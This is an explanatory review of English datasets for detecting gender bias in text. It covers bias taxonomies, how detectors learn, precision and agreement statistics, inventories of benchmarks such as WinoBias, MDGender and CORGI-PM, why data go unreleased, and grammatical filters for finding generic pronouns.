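# Labelled datasets for detecting gender bias in English text: why they are scarce and how they are built

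## What counts as gender bias in a sentence, and what a detector needs from labels

Gender bias in text is wording that implies a prejudice or an unfounded assumption about people because of their gender. It ranges from open insults ("Women are incompetent at work") to pronoun choices that many readers would not notice ("A programmer must carry his laptop with him to work"). Schoolbooks, job advertisements and archive catalogues all contain it, but there is too much of this text for people to check by hand. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have therefore tried to build detectors, which are programs that classify new sentences as gender-biased or not.

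A detector usually learns from a labelled dataset, a collection of texts that people (annotators) have marked as biased or not, sometimes noting the kind of bias. Some newer detectors don't need labelled examples for training, but they still need them for testing, because we can only measure how often a detector is right by comparing its output with human judgments. Many labelled datasets in English cover sexist or misogynistic posts on social media, but few cover quieter forms of bias such as the programmer's pronoun. Part of the difficulty is that researchers have not agreed on what the labels should record.

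### Bias in a text and bias in a model

In this field, "gender bias" can also mean bias in a language-processing system. Hitti, Jang and colleagues (2019), in *Proposed Taxonomy for Gender Bias in Text*, observed that most machine-learning work on gender bias tried to correct existing models, and that little of it examined the writing itself. Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed the work on models, where bias in the training data, pretrained components or algorithms leads to skewed predictions. For example, Hitti and colleagues cite earlier findings that programs for working out which person a pronoun refers to link the pronoun to an occupation more accurately when the pronoun's gender dominates that occupation. The program may show this bias even when the sentence it processes is unbiased.

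Test materials for the two kinds of bias can look alike. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) introduced 2,511 template sentences that combine a verb, an object and an occupation with "him", "her" or "them" to measure which pronoun a language model favours. Like the other benchmarks of model bias listed in inventories of this field, these templates test models, and a detector cannot learn from them which sentences a careful reader would object to.

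Using the word "bias" for different things has caused confusion. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language-processing systems and found that their motivations were often vague and inconsistent. Even papers on the same task defined bias differently. In some, "racial bias" meant bias expressed in a text, while in others it meant bias against the text's author.

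A model's own word associations seem to be a poor substitute for labels. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words of similar meaning lie close together, and a researcher can measure how close "nurse" is to "she" and to "he". Doughman, Khreich and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias in Text*, argued against using that distance to judge new sentences, because the score depends entirely on the texts used to train the embedding and would attribute the model's bias to somebody else's sentence. The objection seems right, because "The nurse finished the shift" is not biased even though "nurse" has strong female associations.

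### Three definitions and three taxonomies

Hitti and colleagues defined gender bias in text as words or grammatical constructions that "connote or imply an inclination or prejudice against one gender". *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) both repeat this definition, which is probably the closest the field has to a standard. Doughman and colleagues defined gender bias in terms of stereotypes, as an exclusionary, implicitly prejudicial or generalised picture of one gender. In *Uncertainty and Inclusivity in Gender Bias Annotation* (2022), Havens, Terras and colleagues defined biased language as language that creates or reinforces unequal power relations among people, whether by harming some through simplified or judgmental wording or by favouring others. They did not limit gender to women and men.

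The programmer's "his" is an example of generic "he", the masculine pronoun for a person of unspecified gender. Grammar books long treated it as the norm, and a writer can use it without ill will. The case for counting it as bias rests more on its effects than on intent. Doughman and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment by John Briere and Cheryl Lanktree in which generic pronouns and masculine nouns made a career in psychology seem less attractive for women than neutral wording did. All three groups of researchers built taxonomies (lists of bias types for annotators to look for) that include such wording.

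Hitti and colleagues divided gender bias into structural and contextual bias. Structural bias comes from a grammatical pattern or a keyword. One subtype is Gender Generalization, in which a gendered pronoun refers back to a gender-neutral term such as "programmer". Another is Explicit Marking of Sex, as in "policemen" for police officers in general. Contextual bias has no rule-based definition, because recognising it takes background knowledge of how a society sees men and women. Hitti and colleagues split it into societal stereotypes, which assign roles ("Senators need their wives to support them throughout their campaign"), and behavioural stereotypes, which assign traits ("All boys are aggressive").

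Doughman and Khreich (2022), in *Gender Bias in Text: Labeled Datasets and Lexicons*, listed five types, each with two subtypes:

- generic pronouns: generic "he" and generic "she"
- stereotyping bias: societal and behavioural
- sexism: hostile and benevolent, the second being the kind that sounds like praise ("They're probably surprised at how smart you are, for a girl")
- exclusionary terms: explicit marking of sex, and new coinages such as "man-bread"
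- semantic bias: metaphors and old sayings

This list revised a 2021 version that had thirteen subtypes, including occupational bias ("Professors are men and elementary teachers are women") and putting the male word first in pairs such as "brothers and sisters". The 2022 list has no entry for word order, so an annotator could mark "brothers and sisters" as biased under the 2021 list but would have no label for it under the 2022 list.

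Havens and colleagues built on the 2019 taxonomy to design their own for catalogue descriptions in a university archive. Their eleven labels fall into three categories. Person Name labels record whether the wording around a name is feminine, masculine, non-binary or unknown. The "unknown" label exists because a description often gives no pronoun or title to go on, and a guess risks misgendering the person. Linguistic labels cover gendered pronouns, gendered roles such as "wife", and generalisations. Contextual labels cover stereotypes, occupations, reclaimed insults and omissions, such as mentioning a woman only as a man's relation. Only three of the eleven (generalisation, stereotype and omission) mark explicitly biased language. Six more (the four Person Name labels, gendered pronoun and gendered role) mark gendered language, which Havens and colleagues wanted to count across a whole collection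 because a catalogue in which "he" far outnumbers every other pronoun leans towards men, even though a single "he" is not biased. The labels for occupations and reclaimed insults belong to neither group. A detector trained on all eleven labels as if each meant "biased" would flag ordinary pronouns.

The table compares the three schemes on five examples. Some entries apply a scheme's definitions to wording that its authors did not themselves discuss.

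| Wording | Hitti and colleagues | Doughman and Khreich | Havens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A programmer must carry his laptop" | Structural: Gender Generalization | Generic pronouns: generic "he" | Linguistic: gendered pronoun, perhaps also generalisation |
| "Policemen work hard to protect our city" | Structural: Explicit Marking of Sex | Exclusionary terms: explicit marking of sex | Linguistic: generalisation |
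| "Senators need their wives to support them" | Contextual: societal stereotype | Stereotyping: societal | Contextual: stereotype |
| "Women are incompetent at work" | Contextual: behavioural stereotype | Sexism: hostile | Contextual: stereotype |
| "Picasso and his mistress", in a list of named sitters | No label | No label | Contextual: omission |

Finer types of bias are easier to disagree about, and even the people who define them can apply them inconsistently. Hitti and colleagues classed the sentence "The event was kid-friendly for all the mothers working in the company" as a societal stereotype, because it treats women as the main carers of children when "parents" would have included more of the staff. Doughman and Khreich class it as societal in the body of their paper but as behavioural in the table that summarises their taxonomy. This inconsistency doesn't matter for a yes-or-no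 detector, but if a detector has to name the type, an annotator who worked from the prose and one who worked from the table would produce contradictory training examples. The problem doesn't arise in the archive taxonomy, because Havens and colleagues merged the two kinds of stereotype into one.

In *Explaining Matters*, Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025) attribute substantial annotator disagreement in a large, well-curated dataset of online sexism to the overlapping boundaries of its fine-grained categories. Hitti and colleagues surveyed 44 people before labelling anything, and 77.3% preferred a plain biased-or-not question to a choice among types of bias. The researchers decided to collect one subtype at a time.

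That solution can train a detector to treat some biased sentences as unbiased. Hitti and colleagues give "A boy will always want to play with his ball" as a counterexample to Gender Generalization. The sentence expresses a stereotype, but "his" assumes nothing because "boy" is already a male word. A dataset that covers only this subtype correctly labels the sentence negative, but a detector trained on that dataset wrongly learns that the sentence has no gender bias at all.

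### How a detector learns, and where a word list is enough

The simplest detector is a lexicon, a list of terms that the program searches for. Doughman and Khreich matched each of their ten subtypes to the method they thought most practical, and chose a lexicon for two, the explicit marking of sex and new coinages. "Policeman" marks sex in the word itself, so a program that finds the word has usually found the bias. It will sometimes be wrong, as with "The policeman who took my statement was called David", because the writer knows whom the word refers to and the 2019 definition counts explicit marking as bias only when the person or group is unknown.

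No list of terms can deal with "Senators need their wives to support them", because "senators", "wives" and "support" are all harmless words. The bias lies in the assumption that a senator has a wife and that her part is to help with the campaign. Replacing "wives" with "staff" removes it. A list that included "wives" would also flag harmless sentences, such as those in wedding reports. Handwritten rules are not much help either, because somebody would have to foresee every combination of role and person that a stereotype might involve. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write that handwritten rules in general are fragile as data change and that people are not good at devising them for some tasks.

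For the other eight subtypes Doughman and Khreich chose supervised learning. In this method a program receives pairs, each a text with the label that people gave it, and works out a way to get from the first to the second that it can apply to texts it has not met. One of the oldest procedures, naive Bayes, shows where the labels enter. During training the program counts two things: what share of the sentences carries each label, and how often each word occurs among all the words under that label. For a new sentence *d* made up of words *w*, it computes for each label *c*

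P(c) × P(w₁|c) × P(w₂|c) × …

and picks the label with the larger product.

Both counts come from the dataset and reflect its peculiarities. Suppose "wives" makes up 9 of every 10,000 words in the biased training sentences and 3 of every 10,000 in the rest. The word then triples the odds of "biased" wherever it appears, including in "Two senators brought their wives to the dinner". Dataset builders often pick sentences that are likely to be biased, since a random sample would contain few, and this distorts the first factor, P(c). If half the training sentences are biased, the program starts from even odds, although the true odds in the text it is used on may be one to fifty or lower.

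Naive Bayes also ignores word order, which is important for working out whom "his" refers to. More recent detectors start with a language model that accounts for word order and train it further on the labelled sentences. They can detect subtler patterns, but they still learn what counts as bias from the labels.

Large language models can sort texts without any training examples, a method called zero-shot classification. In a University of Edinburgh lecture, Ross (2024) says the method takes little human effort but leaves little room for customisation or for analysing errors. *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) reports a trial of several models on comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers gave the models short definitions of types of sexist and misogynistic behaviour but no examples. All the models did well on neutral comments but poorly on several of the rarer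 types, such as victim blaming. Models have improved since, but the researchers could find this weakness only because people had already labelled the comments by type.

### Precision, recall and F1

To test a detector, researchers run it on labelled sentences that it did not train on and count four outcomes: biased sentences that it flags (true positives), unbiased ones that it flags (false positives), biased ones that it misses (false negatives) and unbiased ones that it does not flag (true negatives). *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025) describes workshops where heritage professionals also used a chart of all four counts to review classifiers for the archive taxonomy.

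Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really are biased. Recall is the share of biased sentences that the detector flags. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 50 of 1,000 test sentences are biased and a detector flags 60 sentences, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 30/60, or 0.50, its recall is 30/50, or 0.60, and its F1 is about 0.55. It has made 50 mistakes (30 false alarms and 20 misses), so its accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is 95%. A program that never flags anything also makes 50 mistakes and has the same accuracy, but its recall is zero and its F1 counts as zero. This is why work on rare phenomena tends to report F1, and why high accuracy alone doesn't show that a detector works.

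F1 also has a limitation, since it weighs false alarms and misses equally. Low precision is acceptable if an editor checks every flag by hand, but not if flagged sentences are deleted automatically.

### How far annotators agree

All these scores are calculated as if the human label were correct. That is hard to check directly, because there is no independent record of the truth. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes the usual substitute, in which several people independently label the same items using the same written guidelines, and researchers measure how consistent they are. Consistency is necessary for correct labels but does not guarantee them. For example, annotators who all followed the summary table would agree perfectly that the kid-friendly event is a behavioural stereotype.

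The percentage of items on which two annotators gave the same label is the obvious measure of agreement, but it is badly misleading for rare phenomena. Artstein gives the example of a search for passages in which scientists rename a gene, where about 200 of some 19,000 words were relevant. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text.

Chance-corrected measures deal with this by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that random labelling would have produced. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

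α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa also correct for chance and differ mainly in how they estimate it. Cohen's is for two annotators and uses how often each one chose each label, while Fleiss' pools the labels of any number of annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels, but it allows for missing ones and can count some disagreements as worse than others.

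Now suppose that two annotators label 100 sentences for gender bias, as follows.

| | Annotator B: biased | Annotator B: not biased |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator A: biased** | 1 | 5 |
| **Annotator A: not biased** | 5 | 89 |

They agree on 90 sentences, so raw agreement is 90% and Dₒ is 0.10. They gave 200 labels in total, 12 "biased" and 188 "not biased". Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from this pool differ, which is 2 × 12 × 188 / (200 × 199), or about 0.113. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.113, or about 0.12.

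On a balanced set, with 45 sentences that both annotators called biased, 45 that neither did and the same ten disputes, raw agreement would again be 90%, but expected disagreement would rise to about 0.50 and alpha to 0.80. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect in a study where two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was 0.18 because 52 of the 53 shared verdicts were "yes". When the shared verdicts were rebalanced to 27 and 26, kappa rose to 0.77.

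Some statisticians regard this sensitivity as a defect. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, describes the "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low despite high observed agreement, and an alternative coefficient, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable when one label dominates. For the 100 sentences in the table, AC1 would be about 0.89. For a gender-bias dataset, the lower figure, kappa, is surely more informative, because the two annotators agreed on only one of the 11 sentences that either of them labelled "biased". F1 can also measure their agreement if one annotator's labels are treated as the detector's output and the other's as the correct answers. It is also low, at 0.17, because it leaves out the 89 sentences that neither annotator marked. Havens and colleagues used F1 in this way to compare their annotators.

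The threshold for an acceptable agreement score is a matter of convention. Artstein reports that computational linguists largely treat 0.8 as the mark of reliable labels, but accept somewhat lower values in some circumstances. James cites critics who find fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks, and recommends that researchers publish confidence intervals and look at the pattern of disagreement. Under either approach, the alpha of 0.75 that Doughman and Khreich obtained on their pronoun sentences is open to debate. They took it as confirmation that the data were "clear and unambiguous", a stronger conclusion than the 0.8 convention supports.

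A single agreement score can also hide which distinctions the annotators were able to make. Artstein constructs a case in which two people sort 100 questions and 100 statements into requests for information, offers and assertions. Their agreement is 0.06 on the questions alone and 0.19 on the statements alone, but 0.70 on the two together. The annotators can tell questions from statements, which was not needed, but can hardly recognise offers. Similarly, a dataset that mixed generic pronouns with stereotypes could have a respectable alpha even if nearly all of the agreement came from the pronouns, so a separate figure for each type of bias is more useful than one for the whole dataset.

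## What inventories of existing datasets show, and what blocks their release

In 2022, Doughman and Khreich justified their own labelling work by listing seven existing labelled datasets of roughly 5,000 to 22,000 items each. Six label sexism or misogyny, and the seventh labels people's recollections of harassment. None has labels for generic pronouns, exclusionary terms such as "policemen", or proverbs. Several thousand hand-labelled examples is a respectable size for a dataset, so the shortage they found was mainly one of variety.

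Hitti and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers preferred Twitter posts for studying human bias, and that these posts might capture only one type of it. In *CORGI-PM* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues complained that existing human-annotated corpora covered either bias in single words and grammar or sexism. One of their examples of the grammatical kind is GAP, a collection of Wikipedia passages for testing programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. GAP doesn't label biased writing, so existing corpora may cover even less than they suggest.

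Doughman and Khreich also wrote that nobody had released labelled data for generic pronouns. This seems to conflict with the work of Hitti and colleagues, who had collected human judgments on 1,627 sentences three years earlier. Their annotators labelled 808 of these as Gender Generalizations, and their paper lists a "small labeled dataset" among its contributions. It is unclear whether they put the sentences online. Doughman and Khreich knew the paper well enough to reuse one of its examples, so they probably didn't overlook a public file. Most likely, the dataset existed but was never released, so nobody else could train a detector on it. Even if it was public, 808 biased sentences of a single subtype would be few compared with the sexism collections.

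### Benchmarks that test models

Many resources exist for studying "gender bias", but few are labelled datasets for detecting it in text. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, by Karolina Stańczak and Isabelle Augenstein, reviews 304 papers and tabulates eleven datasets, all presented as ways to test language-processing systems. It gives one sentence to collections for detecting misogynistic or toxic posts. It also lists eight lexicons, but these score words on properties such as how feminine or masculine people find them, which is different from bias. One lexicon gives "bride", which is not a biased word, a score of 0.84 on a scale from −1 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine).

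Template sentences like the 3,160 in WinoBias cannot be used to train a bias detector because their labels identify whom a pronoun refers to, not whether the sentence is biased. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, and the answer is the same when "she" replaces "he". A tester gives both versions to a program and checks whether it does better when the pronoun fits the occupation's stereotype.

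Half of the WinoBias sentences are stereotypical and half are anti-stereotypical, but these halves don't correspond to biased and unbiased text. A sentence that calls a physician "he" is about a particular person, who may well be a man, in which case the pronoun reflects no assumption about gender. A detector trained on these halves would learn to flag any mention of a male doctor or female nurse as biased. Winogender, which has 720 sentences of a similar design, has the same limitation. GAP's labels only identify which named person a pronoun refers to.

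The same objection applies to BUG, a much larger dataset. *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali* (Reaj, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 108,000 English sentences extracted by pattern matching from sources such as Wikipedia and PubMed, a database of medical papers. About 54,000 are stereotypical, 30,000 anti-stereotypical and 24,500 neutral. These labels record whether a person's gender matches the usual expectation for a role, as in "female nurses", so a sentence labelled stereotypical may simply be true.

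Two other benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, come closer to what a detector needs because they contain sentences people wrote to express stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, but they cover nine kinds of prejudice, so only some concern gender. The anti-stereotypical sentences are also poor examples of unbiased writing. Reversing "All boys are aggressive" gives "All girls are aggressive", which is an equally broad generalisation, and a detector trained to accept it would learn to flag only familiar stereotypes.

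A more recent inventory has much the same focus. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, started with 137 candidates and kept 16, although their abstract gives the figure as 24. They included only datasets designed to evaluate fairness in language models. This criterion would exclude a corpus made for training detectors, however good, so the absence of such a corpus from the survey is weak evidence that none exists.

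Researchers are still adding benchmarks of this kind. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* contributed its pronoun templates in 2025, and *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduced 640 English texts for checking whether a language model assigns the wrong gender to people when it summarises or rewrites a passage. A hundred native speakers in Ireland, India and the United States wrote the texts. Their instructions specified how to refer to the main character (by name, title, occupation or family term) and which type of pronoun to use, if any. In one test, a model rewrote a harmless message about a social worker of unstated gender and introduced the assumption that the person was a woman, calling them a "nice lady". The researchers had asked for "safe" texts so that models would not refuse to process them.

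### MDGender: whose gender, rather than whether the text is biased

*Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) presents MDGender, a collection of text labelled for the gender of the person it is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking. It is perhaps the easiest resource to mistake for detection data, because the researchers promise classifiers that can detect "gender bias in arbitrary text". They use "bias" in a statistical sense, to mean that people write about women and men differently enough for a program to guess the gender even without pronouns, names and other openly gendered words. Programs can guess it, so the text as a whole is biased in this sense. This is a reasonable property to measure in a large body of writing, but it doesn't show whether any one sentence is prejudiced.

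The training data came from eight existing collections, including Wikipedia, restaurant reviews and film subtitles. Wikipedia alone supplied about 10 million texts about men and 1 million about women. Most gender labels came from automatic annotation or inference, for example from the character a participant was told to play in a conversation. Where the speaker's or addressee's gender was unknown, the researchers assigned "masculine" or "feminine" at random and switched between them across rounds of training, so that the model would treat the two as about equally likely.

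To get more reliable labels for testing, Dinan and colleagues paid people to hold conversations in assigned roles, then asked annotators to rewrite each utterance so that the gender was clear. For a text about a woman, "I went for a coffee with my friend" was not an acceptable rewrite, but adding "and her dog" made it one. The resulting test set has about 2,300 labels across the three dimensions. The expanded coffee sentence is about a woman but contains no bias, so a detector that treated the feminine label as a sign of bias would misclassify it.

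The classifiers can still point a human reader to interesting passages. When the researchers ran one on 65,000 Wikipedia biographies, the pages that scored as most feminine included many on popular actresses of the mid-20th century. The most strongly gendered paragraph in Linda Darnell's biography described how she interrupted her career because of her husband, which the researchers thought reflected stereotypes about women's work. But the pages that scored as most masculine were mostly about composers and conductors, and a biography is not biased just because its subject is a male composer. Another test used conversations that people had marked as safe or offensive. Among texts that the classifier labelled as about a man or a woman, 81% of the safe ones and 71% of the offensive ones were labelled as about men. The difference is statistically significant, but far too small for the gender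 label to be used to identify offensive text.

The table sets out what the labels in these resources record.

| Resource | Size | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | 3,160 sentences | Which person the pronoun refers to |
| Winogender | 720 sentences | Which person the pronoun refers to |
| GAP | 8,908 examples | Which named person the pronoun refers to |
| BUG | 108,000 sentences | Whether a person's gender fits the stereotype of a role |
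| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 pairs | Which of two sentences is the stereotypical one |
| MDGender test set | About 2,300 labels | Gender of the topic, addressee or speaker |
| ProText | 640 texts | How the main character is named, and with which pronouns |

### What newer English data add

Some later datasets label the text itself. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists a 2023 collection of 1,000 English texts written by GPT and scored from 0 to 1 for degree of gender bias. The scores come from best-worst scaling, in which annotators see a few texts at a time and pick the most and least biased. A graded score suits subtle bias better than a yes-or-no label, but the collection contains no human writing.

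*RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) uses SBIC+, a set of 2,344 English messages that express misogyny by implication. The messages were filtered from two earlier corpora, the Social Bias Inference Corpus and the Implicit Hate Corpus, so SBIC+ contains no new posts. Although it is meant to capture implicit misogyny, it contains more slurs and more openly sexist jokes than an Italian set of 1,120 Facebook comments used in the same work. These jokes share one formula, asking for the difference between women and something else, and a detector could score well on them by learning that formula.

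*Beyond Binary Moderation* also extends the range of text, adding labelled GitHub comments from discussions among people working on software. Both collections still belong to the study of sexism and misogyny, and neither has labels for wording such as a manual's use of "he" for every programmer.

Sorted by the types in Doughman and Khreich's taxonomy, the English data look roughly like this.

| Type of bias | Labelled English data |
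|---|---|
| Sexism, hostile or benevolent | Six of the seven datasets in the 2022 inventory; SBIC+; the GitHub comments |
| Stereotyping | Archive descriptions labelled by Havens and colleagues; parts of the sexism datasets |
| Generic pronouns | 808 positive sentences from Hitti and colleagues; the generic "he" and "she" data of Doughman and Khreich |
| Exclusionary terms | Word lists from Doughman and Khreich; generalisations in the archive descriptions |
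| Metaphors and old sayings | None in these inventories |

The GPT-written texts don't fit into a single row because their score measures how biased a text is, not which type of bias it contains. The table also doesn't show how much the datasets differ in size. The sexism row covers tens of thousands of labelled posts, whereas building the archive data required specialists who could recognise an omission in a catalogue entry. The row for generic pronouns is short partly because they are rare in ordinary prose.

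### CORGI-PM, a Chinese comparison

The Chinese corpus CORGI-PM is a possible model for a broader collection. Zhang and colleagues first used word embeddings to find sentences with strongly gendered vocabulary in existing corpora. This use of embeddings is safer than the one Doughman and colleagues had objected to, because the scores only selected candidates and human annotators decided whether each sentence was biased. The annotators assigned each biased sentence one or more of three types: stereotyped activities and careers, stereotyped descriptions, and openly stated stereotyped attitudes or norms. They also rewrote every biased sentence to remove the bias while keeping its meaning.

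Later papers give different sizes for CORGI-PM. Reaj and colleagues report 32,900 sentences, of which 5,200 are biased. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, report about 329,000, but their own table lists only 25,590 sentences for training, 1,032 for development and 400 for testing. The larger figure is almost certainly an error of one decimal place.

The original paper also gives 32,900 as its headline figure, but reports 22,500 unbiased and 5,200 biased sentences, a total of 27,700. The difference of 5,200 equals the number of rewritten sentences, so the headline figure probably includes them. The paper's table of totals doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because it counts some sentences more than once. For the validation set, it reports 1,391 items by adding the unbiased sentences to the counts for each type of bias, although one sentence can have several types.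 Wu and colleagues list the same set as 516 biased and 516 unbiased sentences, or 1,032. The best estimate is therefore about 27,700 distinct original sentences, plus about 5,200 rewrites.

Even by the corrected count, CORGI-PM is larger than any dataset in the 2022 English inventory. Its unbiased sentences are unusually useful because they came from the same search for gendered vocabulary as the biased ones, so a detector cannot succeed merely by picking out sentences that mention women. However, a detector may be able to use length as a shortcut, since the biased sentences in the training set average 86 characters and the unbiased ones 54. CORGI-PM also has no separate label for generic pronouns, although annotators commonly replaced gendered pronouns with neutral ones when rewriting sentences.

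There is some evidence that translating CORGI-PM from Chinese would not be an easy way to get more labelled English data. Reaj and colleagues machine-translated 100 biased sentences from CORGI-PM and 100 from BUG into Bengali, and one of them checked the results. Only 33% of the CORGI-PM sentences and 24% of the BUG sentences were still biased and made sense in a Bangladeshi context. A translation into English might preserve more, but people would have to label the sentences again to find out.

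### Why datasets stay closed or disappear

Most model benchmarks are easy to obtain. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* classes the majority as public, often under permissive licences, and gives proprietary ownership, privacy and sensitive content as possible reasons for restricting the others. Researchers who write their own templates own the sentences, which describe no real people, and ProText avoided most of the difficulty by paying people to write its text. These problems are worse for detection data, because a detector needs to learn from wording that people have used unprompted, and somebody else usually owns that wording or could be harmed by its publication.

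Twitter, now called X, is the clearest case. It limited how far others could redistribute the text of posts, so many researchers published only each post's ID and label. Anyone who wanted the dataset had to fetch the posts again. This respects a writer's decision to delete a post, but the dataset shrinks whenever a post is deleted or an account is suspended.

The losses are unlikely to be random, since moderators remove abusive posts more often than harmless ones. Suppose a collection starts with 3,000 sexist posts and 7,000 others, and that 40% of the sexist posts and 15% of the others later disappear. Someone who then fetches it gets 1,800 sexist posts and 5,950 others. The sexist share has fallen from 30% to 23%, and the surviving posts are probably milder. Precision and F1 depend on that share, so scores from two teams that fetched the dataset at different times may not be comparable.

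In 2023, Twitter ended the free access through which researchers had collected posts, and Reddit began to charge for large-scale use of its data. A dataset released only as a list of post IDs is of little use to a team that can't afford to retrieve the posts. Reddit also cut off Pushshift, an outside archive from which Dinan and colleagues had earlier obtained 250,000 Reddit utterances for one experiment. Reaj and colleagues, who collected 7,340 Bengali comments from YouTube, also name restricted access to social platforms as an obstacle to finding suitable text.

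Copyright can block the release of labelled text from news articles, textbooks and film scripts, the more formal kinds of writing in which generic pronouns and exclusionary terms often occur. These works are generally under copyright, and a right to read or analyse them does not always include a right to republish their sentences. Dataset builders can use older material instead. Hitti and colleagues took nine of their sources, including a beekeeping manual and a handbook for Boy Scouts, from Project Gutenberg, a library whose books are mostly out of copyright in the United States. Anyone can republish most such text with labels attached. But a detector trained on it learns generic "he" partly from prose written when it was the norm, and may do less well on a modern job advertisement.

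Licences can also affect what researchers study. Dinan and colleagues chose their eight sources only from free and openly available collections, and looked for variety within that group. This made sense because they intended to release their data, but it favours encyclopaedias, reviews and chat over the internal documents of a company or school.

Permission from a publisher or platform doesn't solve the problem of privacy. Removing the username from a post may not hide its author, because a search for the exact words can lead back to the account. If a dataset labels the post "misogynistic", the label is then a public judgment of an identifiable person. Publishing recollections of harassment exposes the victims. Paraphrasing would protect people better, but it could change the wording that a detector has to learn.

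Annotators also need protection. Researchers who study disagreement want each annotator's labels, preferably with some facts about that person. In a team of five, gender and profession may be enough to identify someone and reveal their opinions on hundreds of contentious sentences. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators about the intended uses of CORGI-PM and the privacy issues, and got their confirmation before the work began. Such consent is easier to get from a few recruited annotators than from the thousands of people whose posts make up a social media corpus.

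### What other researchers can obtain

A paper's promise to release a dataset is weak evidence that the dataset is available, and so is a working web page if its files contain only identification numbers. Use by an unconnected team is stronger evidence. By that standard, CORGI-PM is available, since Wu and colleagues trained on it in 2025 for a public competition. Reaj and colleagues used its prepared training and test splits in work published in 2026. They also used BUG and the GPT-written texts. The SBIC+ team had the text of both its parent corpora, but that does not show whether others can download SBIC+ itself.

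In November 2024, the *md_gender_bias* page in the catalogue for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, gave a one-line command for loading MDGender. WinoBias, Winogender, GAP, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are among the benchmarks that the 2025 fairness survey describes as mostly public. People outside Apple may not be able to open the full ProText dataset. Kotek and colleagues say it is on GitHub, but the address they print is on Apple's own domain, not the public GitHub site.

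The main candidate for generic pronouns is Doughman and Khreich's GitHub repository, *Gender Bias Datasets Lexicons*. According to an August 2024 copy of its description, the datasets and word lists cover four subtypes: generic "he", generic "she", explicit marking of sex, and new coinages. The description also includes a table of thirteen subtypes, which matches the 2021 taxonomy rather than the ten-part version in the paper users are asked to cite. Anyone using the files should therefore check which definitions the labels follow. There is no known public copy of the 1,627 sentences judged for Hitti and colleagues.

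## Finding biased pronouns in ordinary text with grammatical rules

Hitti and colleagues used grammatical rules to search old books and legal texts, where they found their 1,627 sentences. Gender Generalization suits this kind of search because it appears as a gendered pronoun that refers back to a gender-neutral word. A program can pick out sentences with that pattern, so people need to judge only a small part of the text.

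An earlier trial suggested that people recognise this form of bias fairly easily. In *A Dataset for Tackling Gender Bias in Text*, Hitti, Jang and colleagues described a website built at a 2018 summer lab, where 365 volunteers each labelled ten sentences from news articles and online magazines. A sentence got a final label once 80% of its judgments agreed. "In general, a nanny is concerned about her reputation amongst parents" met this threshold, with 91% calling it biased. Judgments split 57% to 43% on a sentence about men feeling secure when their partners approve of them, so it stayed unlabelled. The volunteers had no agreed definition to work from. The published sample has only four sentences, so this evidence is weak.

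### Five filters

For the larger search, Hitti and colleagues needed writing about people in general. They expected to find it in laws, guidelines and instructions, so they chose nine such texts from Project Gutenberg, including Magna Carta and a handbook for Girl Scouts. They split the texts into 55,966 sentences and ran five filters in a fixed order, discarding each sentence at the first filter it failed.

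1. **Coreference.** A coreference resolver is a program that groups the words in a text that refer to the same person or thing. In "A programmer must carry his laptop", it should put "a programmer" and "his" in one group, called a cluster. The filter drops sentences that have no cluster.
2. **Gendered pronoun.** The sentence must contain "he", "him", "his", "himself", "she", "her", "hers" or "herself". This removes most sentences about things, such as "A hive must keep its heat".
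3. **Human name.** A name recogniser checks every cluster. If one contains a person's name, the filter drops the sentence, because the pronoun then refers to somebody specific.
4. **Gendered term.** The program looks up the words in each cluster in WordNet, a dictionary database, after a procedure called the Lesk algorithm has chosen the sense that best fits the sentence. If the definition contains a word such as "woman", "boy" or "husband", the sentence goes. WordNet defines "landlady" as "a landlord who is a woman", so "landlady" fails. "Landlord", defined as "a landowner who leases to others", passes.
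5. **Pronoun-only link.** The filter drops sentences whose clusters contain nothing but pronouns, as in "He must carry his laptop". If the text says who "he" is, it does so in another sentence.

One of the researchers' examples, "A politician must not abandon the place where he was brought up", passes all five filters and goes to human labellers. The resolver links "he" to "a politician", and "he" is on the list of pronouns. "A politician" is not a name, nor a word that dictionaries would define by gender. The cluster contains a noun as well as a pronoun. If "Jason" replaces "A politician", the sentence still passes the coreference and pronoun filters, but the name filter removes it.

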